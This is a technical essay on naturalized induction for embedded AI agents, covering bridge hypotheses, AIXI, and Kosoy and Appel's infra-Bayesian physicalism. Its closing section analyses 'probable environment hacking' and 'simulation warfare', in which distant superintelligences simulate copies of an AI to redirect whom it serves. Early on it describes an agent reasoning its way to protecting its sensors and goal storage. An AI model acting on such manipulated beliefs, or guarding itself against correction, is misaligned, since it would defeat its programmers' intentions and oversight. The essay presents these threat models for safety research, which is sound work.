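A copied AI must also work out which machine it is running on. Suppose engineers copy an AI from a server in a white room to a server in a blue room, each with its own camera, and the AI's bridge permanently identifies its inputs with the first server's memory. The copy sees blue walls and concludes that someone has repainted the white room. A revisable bridge would have given both servers some weight, so the copy could have identified its server from the first camera frame. If the rooms look alike, no frame can distinguish them, and the AI must rely on anthropic reasoning.

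Bridges can also connect an AI to its own internal state. A reading of how much memory is in use is evidence that the universe contains a copy of the AI with at least that much memory. In another version of the example, Cai has a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right, and it wants as many gray tiles as possible. It infers that its actions depend on its sensor and that a broken sensor would mean fewer gray tiles, so it protects the sensor without having learned to fear damage. The same reasoning applies to its memory and the part that stores its goals. A good bridge also includes the conditions under which no data arrive at all, so Cai can expect to stop seeing colors if an anvil falls on it.

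This is an advantage over the pain sensors that AIXI's defenders propose, because the designers don't have to foresee each danger. But nobody can build such an AI yet, and Bensinger says that even a formal account of how bridge hypotheses should work is an open problem.

### Soares's three open questions

Solomonoff induction solves a precisely stated problem, and Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, tried to state the problem of naturalized induction just as precisely. This requires a set of environments, a way to score an agent in each one, and a weight for each environment.

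In Solomonoff's problem, an environment M is any Turing machine that prints bits one after another. Before each bit, the predictor A receives all the earlier bits and outputs A_t, its probability that the next bit M_t will be a 1. Its score in that environment is

S_M(A) = Σ [M_t log A_t + (1 − M_t) log(1 − A_t)], over all steps t.

Only one of the two terms counts at each step. With base-2 logs, a predictor that assigns 90 percent probability to a 1 adds −0.15 to its score if a 1 arrives and −3.32 if a 0 arrives, so good predictors have scores close to zero. The final score is the sum over all environments of 2^(−length(M)) × S_M(A), and the problem is to find the predictor that maximizes it. Hutter's problem has the same form, except that the agent also acts and its score in each environment is its total reward. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the weighted sum of these rewards as a measure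 of intelligence, and AIXI is the agent that maximizes it.

Soares could not fill in any of the three parts for an agent inside its environment. Testing the agent on all Turing machines would be strange, because almost none of them contain it. Testing it only on those that do would require a satisfactory definition of what it means for a machine to contain an algorithm, and nobody has one. The set must also include the real world. Current physics seems computable to any precision we like, but the world's basic laws might still surprise us, as they surprised scientists who thought the world was Newtonian.

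Scoring is difficult because an embedded agent can change what it has to predict. A robot that covers its own camera will predict every frame correctly, and a score like Solomonoff's rewards it for this. Soares leaves open whether an agent should get credit for building new sensors or for making its surroundings more predictable. Weighting the environments is also difficult, since program length measures simplicity for Turing machines but may not do so for "possible realities".

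The box with the thermometer illustrates a further difficulty with agents that act. In Hutter's problem, an environment responds only to the agent's outputs, so no environment in the set can respond to the heat of the agent's computing. Wyeth replies that a practical agent can learn how its computations affect the thermometer, but this does not solve the problem of grading the agent. Grading the agent requires knowing what would have happened if it had chosen differently. In a deterministic world that contains the agent, it could not have chosen differently, and Soares says that nobody yet understands how to define the alternative.

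Goals also need something like a bridge. Soares imagines grading agents by how much diamond (carbon atoms each bonded to four others) they make. The agent's best model of the world may describe quantum fields and contain no list of atoms. Someone would then have to find the atoms in the model before measuring the amount of diamond. Soares calls this task *ontology identification*. An AI that serves its programmers' wishes would have to find the programmers and their wishes in its model, which is surely harder.

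### A model smaller than its world

A Solomonoff inductor runs every possible program, so it can include a full simulation of whatever world it is predicting. An agent that is part of a world cannot fully simulate that world. According to Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, one of the main obstacles is that embedded agents "must rely on models that fit within the modeled environment".

Soares shows that limiting the size of the hypotheses doesn't help much. An inductor that considers a million programs and runs each for at most 1,000 steps between inputs may need a billion steps in total, and the world that computes the inductor must take at least as many. But every world the inductor considers takes at most 1,000 steps, so it gives zero probability to any world that could contain it.

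An inductor with no true hypothesis may still have many useful ones, just as a short program can predict where a ball will land without simulating its atoms. But without a grain of truth it loses Solomonoff's error bound, so its success depends on how good its approximations are. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* makes the stronger claim that embedded agents face several other problems that better approximations won't solve, though it treats AIXI as informative about agents whose hypotheses are nearly good enough.

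An agent that is part of the world can't model itself in full detail. A city map that showed everything in the city, including the map itself, would have to contain a smaller copy of the map, and so on without end. A program can contain its own source code, but this leaves out the current contents of its memory and the voltages in its circuits. So an embedded agent must hold beliefs about a world and a self that it can't fully compute. Soares concludes that naturalized induction needs a theory of *logical uncertainty*, which assigns probabilities to things that follow from what the agent knows but that it hasn't worked out, such as the trillionth digit of pi. In 2015, he found no satisfactory theory.

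### The agent as bits on a tape

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) had already removed the boundary between agent and environment, in two stages. The first stage moved the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes a new version of itself, and the environment may install it, alter it or erase it. A separate device with unlimited computing power still runs the agent's code. Even in this setting, no agent can match every other agent in all environments, because for each agent there is an environment that gives it no reward and all the others full reward.

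Next they let the environment do the computing. We can picture a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes this tape by its ordinary rules, and there is no special channel for inputs or actions. If π_t stands for the contents of the agent's tape at step t, the value of a history is

V(π_1 … π_(t−1)) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_1 … π_(t−1)) × [γ_t u(π_1 … π_t) + V(π_1 … π_t)], over all possible contents π_t.

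Here ρ is the probability that the environment writes those contents next. The utility u, between 0 and 1, measures how much the programmers like the history so far, and γ_t is a weight that keeps the total finite. The programmers choose only the starting program π_1, and the environment determines everything after that. The best agent is the π_1 with the highest value among those short enough for the programmers to write.

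Orseau and Ring give the example of a cellular automaton in which the agent begins as a square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart". Utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives, but moving patterns from outside the square can destroy it. Suppose one design survives for 10 steps in nine surroundings out of ten and for 1,000 steps in the tenth, while another always survives for 50. If every step counts equally, the first design averages 109 steps and is the better agent. The calculation doesn't involve sensors or beliefs, so the best design may contain a model of itself or may just have a thick wall.

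The formula describes clearly what programmers are trying to do, but it gives them little help in doing it. The calculation requires ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into it, since it represents the universe we live in. Soares objects that ρ must already contain our beliefs about the environment, so the formula takes the solution to the induction problem as one of its inputs. Wyeth and Hutter complain that the model assumes too little. For a designer, this means that the formula can rank finished programs but doesn't show how to write one, or whether a good one would use bridge hypotheses.

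The model has still been useful for stating problems. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) calls it a better fit for the real world than the usual framework. In the work it presents, Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent that sees its future versions as part of the environment can run into problems of self-reference. In one model based on formal logic, a naive design can put off an important task forever. Orseau and Ring also note that their framework can be used to ask which environments most probably produced the bits that make up an agent, but they don't try to answer this. An AI that asked this about itself would be looking for the cause of its whole existence, and its inputs would be only part of the evidence.

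### Whether physics already includes the bridge

If the world is purely physical, a complete physical theory should also explain the AI's inputs. A separate bridge between physics and inputs then looks like a remnant of the dualism that naturalized induction was meant to remove. One early reader asked Bensinger to imagine an AI made of gears and pulleys. An observer might find it convenient to describe some gears as processing information, but nothing in the machine separates them from the rest of the world.

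Bensinger agrees that the separation isn't in the world, but he thinks it belongs in the AI's description of the world. An AI needs one process that takes in data and another that holds expectations, and the data are useless if they can't change the expectations. He considers an AI that examines itself under a microscope and finds that its transistors have either positive or negative voltages. It also knows that its visual data consist of 1s and 0s, but it still has to find out whether a positive voltage is a 1 or a 0. So good physics can shrink the bridge to a single bit, plus whatever it takes to specify which transistors are meant, but can't remove it.

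Giving up the distinction altogether also causes errors. TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from the 1970s, represented falling as gravity moving someone, as if gravity were a character. When Henry Ant fell into a river, the program inferred that gravity must be in the river too. Henry had a friend nearby who could rescue him, but the program concluded that gravity drowned because it had no friends and couldn't swim.

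Readers of Bensinger's posts suggested other ways to handle the bridge. One of them, Manfred, described the reverse of AIXI, an agent that has only a model of the world and represents each perception as a change in that model. This agent would still need a rule for which change to make when it receives cyan, and it couldn't revise that rule unless the rule was among its beliefs. Another reader proposed giving the agent an innate model of reality that already contains bridging rules, and mapping all its later hypotheses onto this model. This gives a definite answer to who sets the prior, but the designers then have to get the innate model right.

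A better objection is that AIXI's hypotheses already contain bridges. A program that prints the right percepts for a physical world has to compute the world, find the relevant events and translate them into percepts. One commenter pointed out that AIXI would soon work out the effect of a lens that turned images upside down, and asked how a retina differs from a lens. For ordinary sensors, this seems correct. AIXI would handle Cai's rewired sensor by switching to a program with a different translation at the end. But each of AIXI's programs ends by delivering percepts in a fixed format to a reasoner outside the program. None of them can describe a fault that rewrites that reasoner, although a person can easily imagine a pill that erases memories. The dispute is therefore about the last step, from the input to the reasoner.

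Some readers doubted that this step needs special treatment. One argued that people grow up as intuitive dualists and still learn that drugs and head injuries affect how they think, so a capable AI could presumably learn it too. Bensinger conceded that if a crude patch made AIXI's errors harmless, there would be no need to abandon Solomonoff induction. He doubted that a patch would be enough, because an AI needs to know much more about the physical basis of its thinking than what would kill it. Later work on AIXI variants has made his doubt less convincing than it was in 2013, though they still assume far more computing power than any machine has.

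The remaining disagreement was over how strange a hypothesis the AI should be able to consider. A reader pointed out that if our universe were a simulation run in a world with very different laws, an AI that could consider only familiar physics would never find out. Another added that evidence can correct a prior that is somewhat too high, but never a prior of zero. Bensinger replied that human designers have to check the prior before they turn the AI on. They know how to measure the complexity of a computable hypothesis, but have no agreed measure for an uncomputable one, and giving the wrong hypothesis a little too much weight could be a serious mistake. Both points seem right, so designers can't safely exclude uncomputable hypotheses, but they don't know how much weight to give them.

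### Updateless decision theory

Three of Bensinger's readers, Jim Babcock, Vladimir Slepnev and Wei Dai, thought *updateless decision theory* made bridges unnecessary. In this theory, which Dai proposed in 2009, the agent doesn't update its beliefs about the world when an input arrives. It chooses a policy, a table of which output to give for each possible input, and then looks up the input it has received.

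The agent starts with a prior over programs that compute whole worlds, none of which marks where the agent is. It also has a description of its own program. For each policy, it tries to work out what would happen in those worlds if its program followed that policy. Suppose Cai can receive cyan or yellow and can then push or wait, which gives it four policies. If "push on yellow, wait on cyan" would lead to an average of 12 gray tiles and no other policy to more than 9, Cai adopts it. Cai never has to decide whether yellow means that a tile is white, because the consequences of each policy already depend on how the world's tiles feed into Cai's program, wherever that program runs.

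Critics in the thread replied that this still divides reality in advance into a world and a program with fixed inputs and outputs. Defenders answered that a preprocessor could convert any sensory data into one digital format before the agent receives it. The critics then asked what happens when engineers add a sensor, since the old table has no column for it. They considered treating the upgrade as the agent building a successor with a new table, but thought this would replace one unsolved problem with another, because nobody had worked out how an agent can justify trusting a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. They preferred an AI that could learn to treat any event in its memory as an observation. Bensinger said he didn't understand the theory well enough to judge it.

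Updateless decision theory removes the belief that cyan means black, but the agent then needs to know which physical processes run its program, because its policy has consequences only through them. Some defenders said that any structure logically equivalent to the agent's source code would count as running it, even one that arose by natural selection inside a cellular automaton. This works for a perfect copy, but a real chip overheats and radiation flips its bits, so it matches the source code only most of the time. The theory therefore needs another rule to determine whether the chip is still running the agent.

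## A theory that asks which computations the universe runs

In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, and Alexander Appel (Diffractor, from the swimming example) proposed a rule for deciding which programs a physical system is running, as part of a theory they call *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. An agent using this theory describes the world without mentioning its own inputs. It then works out which programs that world runs, looks for its own program among them, and checks what inputs the program receives there.

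### Sets of probabilities

An agent inside the world can't fit a complete description of the world into any of its hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel respond by allowing a hypothesis to leave some facts about the world unspecified. A Bayesian who doesn't know whether a lamp is on must still choose a single probability, such as 40 percent. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy described an agent that uses an interval instead, such as 30 to 45 percent. This is called *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight. The agent judges each choice by whichever probability in the interval is worst for that choice. A ticket that pays $1 if the lamp is on is therefore worth 30 cents to it, and a ticket that pays $1 if the lamp is off is worth 55 cents. It would still pay a dollar for both tickets together, because one of them must win.

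With more than two outcomes, the interval becomes a set of probability distributions. The set must be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Economists already used such sets, and Kosoy and Appel combined them with the theory of learning agents.

An agent might see an endless sequence of bits in which every odd-numbered bit is 0 and the even-numbered bits follow no pattern it can find. Its hypothesis can be the set of all distributions that make the odd bits certain to be 0, whatever the even bits do. The agent will bet heavily on the odd bits but, because it considers the worst case, nothing on the even ones. If the true process is anywhere in the set, the agent can expect to do at least as well as it calculated.

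In *14*, a later episode of the podcast, Filan (2022) asked Kosoy what would be lost by the seemingly simpler approach of averaging over the set and treating the even bits as fair coin flips. She answered that wrong beliefs about the even bits can spoil the agent's beliefs about the odd ones.

For example, suppose a Bayesian agent has two hypotheses. In "strict", the odd bits are always 0 and the even bits are fair coin flips. In "noisy", each odd bit has a 90 percent chance of being 0, and each even bit has a 90 percent chance of being 1. The sequence then begins with twenty repetitions of 01. Strict assigns each repetition a probability of 0.5 and noisy assigns it 0.81, so each repetition multiplies the odds in favor of noisy by 1.62, and all twenty multiply them by more than 15,000. The agent is now nearly certain of noisy and expects one odd bit in ten to be a 1, though every odd bit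 so far has been 0. A hypothesis that got both kinds of bits right would solve the problem, but the even bits may be too complicated for any hypothesis the agent can compute. Kosoy criticizes Bayesian agents for ruling out this possibility, since they are certain the world is simple enough for them to model.

### Programs and physics in one hypothesis

A hypothesis in infra-Bayesian physicalism covers both the state of the physical world, which may be its entire history, and a table that lists the output of every program. Each hypothesis can describe the world in its own vocabulary, such as quantum fields or black and white tiles. The agent can't compute the whole table, so it has Knightian uncertainty about most of the entries. Even programs that never finish get an entry, which Kosoy considers harmless because no observation could contradict such an entry.

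Facts about what programs output and facts about the physical world belong in one hypothesis because they can depend on each other. Someone who types a long multiplication into a calculator doesn't know the answer or which digits will appear on the screen, but does know that the two will match. Kosoy and Appel use such connections to define what it means for the universe to run a program. The agent supposes that the program outputs 0, by keeping only the distributions in its set that rule out every other output, and looks at what the physical world would be like. It then does the same for an output of 1. If the two worlds would differ, the universe is running the program.

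Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, illustrates this with 7 × 9. The universe has not run this computation if nothing in its history would differ if the answer were 42 instead of 63. In such a universe, nobody has ever entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

### A universe with one lamp

The smallest useful example has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one lamp, which is on or off. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the program's output.

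If the lamp is wired to the program, an output of 0 leaves it off and an output of 1 turns it on. The two supposed outputs lead to worlds with nothing in common, so the agent is certain that the universe runs the program. If the lamp is loose and stays off whatever the program outputs, the two worlds are identical, and the agent has no reason to think that the program is running.

A faulty lamp falls in between. Suppose it is on 10 percent of the time if the output is 0 and 80 percent of the time if the output is 1. The two distributions share 10 percentage points of "on" and 20 of "off", so they overlap by 30 percent. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program is not running can be as high as this overlap, but no higher. The faulty lamp behaves exactly like a lamp that follows the program 70 percent of the time and ignores it the other 30 percent, when it comes on one time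 in three.

Updateless decision theory lacked this kind of rule. An overheating chip's behavior still depends on what the agent's source code would output, and the theory discussed here turns the strength of that dependence into a probability.

### How the agent finds its own program

An agent's source code takes the history of its observations and actions as input and outputs the next action. A standard trick called quining lets a program obtain its own source code, so the agent can consider whether a hypothetical universe runs this code, and on which histories.

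Kosoy gives the example of an agent working out whether a hypothesis implies that it will see a red room. The agent first supposes that its program, given a red room as input, would raise its left hand, and then supposes that it would raise its right. If the physical world under the hypothesis differs between the two cases, that world runs the agent's program on the input "red room", so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one. Seeing a red room is then evidence for hypotheses in which the universe runs the agent's program on that input.

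Cai, the agent that saw colors, had to guess that black tiles look cyan. Under Kosoy and Appel's theory, Cai would ask whether a given grid would develop differently if Cai's program chose "push" rather than "wait" after receiving cyan. If so, that grid contains a Cai that receives cyan. Cai doesn't need a bridge hypothesis to translate tiles into colors, because its source code determines which events count as its inputs.

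Kosoy wants to do without separate bridges mainly because they make the simplicity prior favor strange hypotheses. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. To an AI whose hypotheses are about its inputs, "ordinary physics, until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes" is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis, since nothing in the laws of nature refers to that camera. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, the hypothesis would have to describe the camera in terms of particles or fields, which takes many more bits. An AIXI-like agent would learn that the constant doesn't change after its camera had been covered a few times, but until then it would take the possibility far too seriously.

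The agent can also use evidence about its own origins. Evolution explains why people exist, and people count this as evidence for evolution. A Cartesian agent can't reason this way, because its hypotheses begin with its first input and assume that it exists. Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis has more influence on what the agent does if it makes it likely that the universe runs the agent's program.

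However, the agent still has to learn how physics connects to programs, and this connection is now part of its joint belief. When Filan asked how much work it takes to specify the connection, Kosoy replied that the agent starts with a prior that allows any connection and narrows it down with evidence. She and Appel expect the right connection to take far fewer bits to specify than a bridge hypothesis. This is plausible for a universe whose laws make its later states depend on computation in an obvious way, but they have not written down the simplicity prior, so nobody can calculate the difference. Kosoy thinks such a prior would be easy to construct by giving Solomonoff's programs access to an oracle whose answers the agent treats with Knightian uncertainty.

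### Why the number of copies doesn't matter

The test for whether a universe runs a program has only one answer for each input, however many machines are involved. A universe where eighty identical computers run the agent on the same history counts the same as a universe where one computer does.

Kosoy defends this by asking what counts as a second copy. Two servers in different rooms seem to be two copies, and presumably still are in the same room. But a single server might compute every byte twice to guard against cosmic rays, and another might just have thicker wires. She sees no principled place to draw the line between one copy and two, so she denies that the number of copies means anything. Philosophers who study anthropic reasoning disagree about this conclusion, and some think that a universe with ten copies of an observer is ten times as likely to be the observer's own.

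A hypothesis may imply that the universe runs copies of the agent that see different things, such as one that sees a red room and one that sees a green room. The agent then expects both observations. In the extreme case, a universe that runs every program contains the agent with every possible history. Kosoy and Appel argue that a hypothesis that describes such a universe would usually have little influence on the agent, because everything happens there whatever the agent decides.

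### The definitions

Let Γ be the set of possible output tables and Φ the set of possible physical states, both finite. A *contribution* is like a probability distribution, except that its weights may add up to less than 1. A hypothesis Θ is a closed, convex set of contributions on pairs (y, x), where y is a table in Γ and x is a state in Φ. It must contain at least one full probability distribution and every contribution smaller than one of its members.

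The *bridge transform* adds a third item to each pair. This is α, the set of tables that the physical world leaves open. If all the tables in α give the same output for some program, the physical world has settled that output, and the program is running. The transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), contains every contribution on triples (y, α, x) that meets two conditions:

1. It gives weight only to triples in which y belongs to α.
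2. Take any rule s that turns each table y into a table s(y). Apply it to every triple, delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then drop α. The contribution on pairs that remains must belong to Θ.

The idea behind condition 2 is that if physics really leaves an output open, the agent can change that output without contradicting its hypothesis. With only one program, a table is a single 0 or 1, and the conditions are easy to check for the lamp.

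| Triple | Wired lamp | Loose lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Output 0, lamp off, both outputs open | Fails | Passes |
| Output 0, lamp off, only output 0 open | Passes | Passes |

When both outputs are open, changing the 0 to a 1 gives "output 1, lamp off". The wired-lamp hypothesis excludes this pair, but the loose-lamp hypothesis allows it. When only output 0 is open, condition 2 deletes the changed triple, so nothing is left to conflict with either hypothesis.

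The same calculation shows why Kosoy and Appel can't use ordinary probabilities. Suppose an agent considering the loose lamp gives each output a probability of 50 percent instead of having Knightian uncertainty. The lamp has nothing to do with the program, so a distribution in which both outputs are always open ought to pass. But a rule that changes every 0 to a 1 moves all of the weight to output 1, while the hypothesis gives this output only half. The distribution fails, and the only full distributions that pass are those in which the physical world has settled the output. The agent therefore wrongly concludes that the program is running. Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities, the transform implies, more or less, that every program is always running. Knightian uncertainty avoids this because the hypothesis also includes the distribution that puts all of its weight on output 1, so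 the distribution with both outputs open passes.

An agent with several hypotheses has to transform each one before averaging them. Suppose a lamp shows the program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite under another. The program is running under both. If the agent averaged the two equally before transforming them, the lamp would carry no information about the output, and the program would seem not to matter.

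### Choosing a policy

The agent chooses a policy π, which gives an action for every possible history. It has a loss function L(y, α), which measures how bad things are given the outputs of programs and which of them the universe has settled. The loss of a policy is

Loss(π) = max Σ θ(y, α) × L(y, α),

where the maximum is over all the contributions θ in the transformed prior that are consistent with the agent following π. The agent picks the policy with the smallest loss, so it prepares for the worst case that its beliefs allow.

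Kosoy and Appel's tentative definition of "consistent with following π" requires the output of the agent's program to match π only on histories that the universe has run from the beginning, with the actions the agent would really have taken. Someone could also run the program on a false history, for instance one in which the programmers approved a plan they had never seen. If the agent had to take responsibility for what its program does there, it could never rely on its memory, and it couldn't learn. The agent instead treats a copy that starts with invented memories as part of its environment.

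The loss function doesn't mention the physical state x. Kosoy explains that a loss function about physical objects would need a translation from quarks to paperclips, and the problem with bridges would return in the agent's values. A paperclip maximizer must instead choose a theory of physics in which paperclips are well defined, and aim to have the universe run computations of that physics that contain many paperclips. Soares's diamond-making agent would do the same with diamond.

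It follows that a simulated paperclip is as good as a steel one. Filan found this odd, since an agent could no longer prefer a quantum universe that simulates a classical one to a classical universe that simulates a quantum one. Kosoy accepts this consequence and says it can be seen as objectionable or liberating. The idea is more appealing for people than for paperclips, because many philosophers already believe that a perfect simulation of a person would be a person. But it is a serious drawback for someone who asks an AI for a strawberry, since the AI would count a simulated one as just as good.

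### Proofs and conjectures

Kosoy and Appel proved that the bridge transform exists for every hypothesis on finite sets, and that dropping α from it gives back the original beliefs. They also proved that narrowing a hypothesis never adds possibilities to its transform. Another theorem covers the case where there is a boundary between agent and environment. Rewriting a Cartesian hypothesis in the new form leaves each policy's loss unchanged, provided that the environment doesn't simulate the agent in situations that never occur. These results show that the definitions are coherent, but not that an agent using them would learn anything.

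The theory would need something like Solomonoff's error bound for that, and it doesn't have one. Kosoy told Filan she expects at least a simple guarantee to hold: if the agent can do an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, without losing anything by doing it, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. She also conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree with each other, because their priors no longer depend on their points of view, and she hopes this would protect them from manipulation. She had not proved either claim at the time of the interview.

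Such an agent is uncomputable if its prior is like Solomonoff's, as AIXI is. Simpler priors make it computable, though running it might require a very large amount of computation. AIXI can't simply adopt the theory, because it has no finite source code to look for.

### The monotonicity principle

In the table above, the hypothesis of a loose lamp allows the program to be either idle or running. In general, the transform can make an agent certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't. According to Kosoy, this is because any description of the world might leave out detail. An agent that describes the world in terms of tennis balls could be missing a computation in the atoms, and one that describes it in terms of quantum fields could be missing a computation in something smaller.

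This restricts what the agent can want, because it plans for the worst case. Suppose the program is a person in agony, and the agent assigns a loss of 10 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. A switch connects the program to the lamp. If the switch is on, the program certainly runs and the loss is 10. If the switch is off, the program might still be running somewhere, so the worst-case loss is also 10 and the agent has no reason to leave the switch off.

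A preference against running a program therefore has no effect, and Kosoy and Appel conclude that a loss function may as well satisfy the *monotonicity principle*, which says that for given program outputs, the loss must never rise when more programs run. Suppose an agent cares only about whether it experiences a red room or a green one. Experiencing neither must be at least as bad as experiencing just one, and experiencing both must be at least as good as experiencing just one. The agent may strongly prefer the green room to the red one, but it can't prefer experiencing nothing to experiencing the red room. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst possible outcome and another copy of itself can never make things worse. If it cares about the whole world, nothing is worse than the destruction of everything.

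Most people disagree, since they can imagine lives worse than no life and would rather a universe full of torture did not exist. An AI that had to adopt human preferences in monotonic form would get these cases wrong.

Kosoy and Appel saw the problem from the start and listed several possible responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution had no reason to make them so. The formalism may be wrong. People who seem to prefer death to suffering may give some probability to an afterlife. Or the odd conclusions may be correct, and people should accept them. The afterlife explanation seems especially unconvincing, because many people who are sure there is no afterlife still consider some fates worse than death.

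They also argued that the practical damage might be small. An AI with monotonic preferences would choose badly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only after a great deal had already gone wrong. It might also create several separate worlds of which only some are good, though they saw little incentive for this unless the AI was trying to satisfy several users at once. This seems too optimistic, because a capable AI might simulate people in detail to predict what they will do, and a monotonic agent would see no harm in the simulated people's suffering.

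About a year later, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and every way she knew to resolve it required accepting something philosophically strange. But she had found no new problems, and the theory was still her best guess about naturalized induction.

### A version without the principle

Ogren presents a later version of the theory that removes the restriction, using mathematics he credits to Kosoy. It replaces the original transform with a *conservative bridge transform*, which keeps the possibilities in which the physical world determines as little as possible, then adds only what consistency requires. For the loose lamp, it keeps the triple in which both outputs are open and drops the one in which only output 0 is open. The agent can now be certain that the program isn't running. In the example of the person in agony, leaving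 the switch off has a loss of 0 and turning it on has a loss of 10, so the agent leaves it off.

The change allows much more humanlike preferences. An agent can care about all of its copies that have different experiences, whereas in the original theory a selfish agent cared only about the copy that was best off. The agent can also avoid simulating a person in detail when a rough prediction is enough. Ogren points out that someone can predict that an experience would be unpleasant without running the full computation of having it.

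A drawback of the conservative transform is that learning more can add possibilities that the agent had ruled out. Suppose an agent knows that the lamp is loose and has no idea what the program outputs. The transform makes it certain that the program isn't running. The agent then learns that the output is 0. Only one table is left, so the physical world now allows only one output, and the agent must conclude that the program is running. This makes some sense, since an agent that has worked out the output is part of the universe and has presumably run the computation. But then it should not have been certain earlier that the program wasn't running. In Ogren's own counterexample, an agent starts by allowing every combination of computations and physics, and the transform makes it confident that the two are unconnected.

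Kosoy and Appel considered a very similar repair in 2021. They rejected it because it broke the rule that narrowing a hypothesis never adds possibilities, and they expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn. Ogren shows that the new transform has several other desirable properties, such as giving the same result whether it is applied once or twice, but his results don't address this worry. He calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap in infra-Bayesian physicalism, and without such a theory nobody can tell how much the repair would harm learning.

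## How beliefs about causes could be manipulated

In the keystroke example, the AI had to choose between a programmer, a cat and a faulty cable as the cause. The problem is harder if one possible cause is someone who wants the AI to reach a particular conclusion and can make that conclusion reasonable. Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* that an AI that asks what causes its inputs could face such an attacker. He calls the attack *probable environment hacking* because it changes which environment the AI considers most probable.

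The attacker is a *distant superintelligence*, an agent that is far more capable than the AI and has no ordinary causal contact with it. It may be too far away for any signal to reach us, or in another possible universe. It can't affect the AI's code, cables or programmers, but it can create other AIs.

### From copies to control

Suppose the AI has a "do what I mean" design, so it serves the wishes of whoever caused its keystrokes. A distant superintelligence wants this AI to fill the nearby stars with some product that the superintelligence has chosen. It works out what the first powerful AIs of young civilizations are probably like and runs a thousand simulations of this one. Each simulated AI sees an office through a camera, drafts a plan, asks for permission, and receives the same seven keystrokes.

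The copies don't have to be perfect. They only have to match the AI in the respects it can check.

The AI now has 1,001 candidates for what it might be, one real AI with human programmers and a thousand copies run by a simulator. If it considers each equally likely, the probability that it is in a simulation is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9 percent. Further evidence doesn't help it tell which candidate it is, because a simulator can show its copies whatever the real AI would see. This includes the chair, which counted against the programmer earlier when it was empty.

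The AI defined "the programmers" as the cause of the keystrokes it receives, so the phrase now refers to the most probable cause, which is the superintelligence or simulated people whose wishes the superintelligence has invented. If those people want the stars filled with the product, the AI concludes that this is what "approve" meant. An AI inside a simulation does little harm by acting on this conclusion. But the original AI reasons in the same way, so it fills the real stars with the product, even though its real programmers typed what they meant and nobody altered its code.

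*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a similar attack on a system that only predicts, and calls it "simulation warfare". Humans feed some data to a naturalized predictor and ask what comes next. Alien civilizations guess what the data will be, build many predictors of their own, and feed each one the guessed data followed by a message that would let the aliens take over the humans' system. If the aliens guess well, most predictors in the universe that have received this data will then receive the message. The humans' predictor can't distinguish itself from the others, so it forecasts the message too.

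An AI that could somehow recognize a simulation could still be manipulated. The same post points out that the aliens could use spare galaxies to create "zoos", physical planets much like those on which life evolves, and use nanobots there to influence what the AI's programmers and other inhabitants say.

### When the attack works by default

According to Arbital, the attack should succeed by default under three conditions:

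1. The AI uses naturalized induction, or something similar, to reason about what causes its sense events.
2. The AI believes that distant superintelligences probably use a logical decision theory and care what happens in the part of the universe that our civilization could affect.
3. The AI has a preference framework that someone can redirect by changing its beliefs about its environment.

An AI that only extends patterns in the keystrokes it receives, without reasoning about who typed them, doesn't meet condition 1, though a predictor that uses the universal prior may have a related problem. Condition 2 fails if the AI believes that superintelligences care only about their own surroundings, since they would then gain nothing from influencing it. An AI that halts whenever a certain key is pressed, regardless of who it thinks pressed it, doesn't meet condition 3, at least for halting.

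Yudkowsky says that the immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of distant superintelligences, so none has to exist for the manipulation to work. An AI convinced that a superintelligence was simulating it would serve that imagined superintelligence even if no superintelligence existed. If the AI never considered the possibility, the original would keep serving its programmers even if a superintelligence ran a million copies of it. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* says the danger doesn't arise for an AI that can't model such minds or reason about logical decision theories. This is one reason Yudkowsky's main advice is to keep most AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences at all.

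The same entry treats blackmail as a separate danger. A blackmailed AI knows what its programmers want, but imagines a hostile superintelligence doing something terrible unless the AI changes its goals. An AI that refuses all threats might resist this. Probable environment hacking involves no threat, because the AI believes it is doing what its programmers want.

### Why a superintelligence would bother

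A superintelligence gains nothing from its simulations unless the real AI expects them, and it cannot tell the AI about them. Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs a connection between the superintelligence's actions and the AI's beliefs. Logical decision theory is supposed to provide that connection. An agent following this theory chooses as if it also determined the output of every computation that mirrors its own.

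Suppose the simulations use 1 unit of the superintelligence's resources, and it values control over everything our civilization could ever reach at 1,000,000 units. These numbers are invented, but simulating an early AI presumably takes a tiny amount of resources compared with what that control is worth. There are four possible outcomes.

| Superintelligence | AI | Value to the superintelligence |
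|---|---|---|
| Runs the simulations | Expects them | 999,999 |
| Runs the simulations | Doesn't expect them | −1 |
| Doesn't run them | Expects them | 1,000,000 |
| Doesn't run them | Doesn't expect them | 0 |

A superintelligence that uses causal decision theory won't run the simulations, because they can't affect anything in the AI's world and not running them saves 1 unit whatever the AI believes. An AI that understands this will predict that there are no simulations, so the attack fails.

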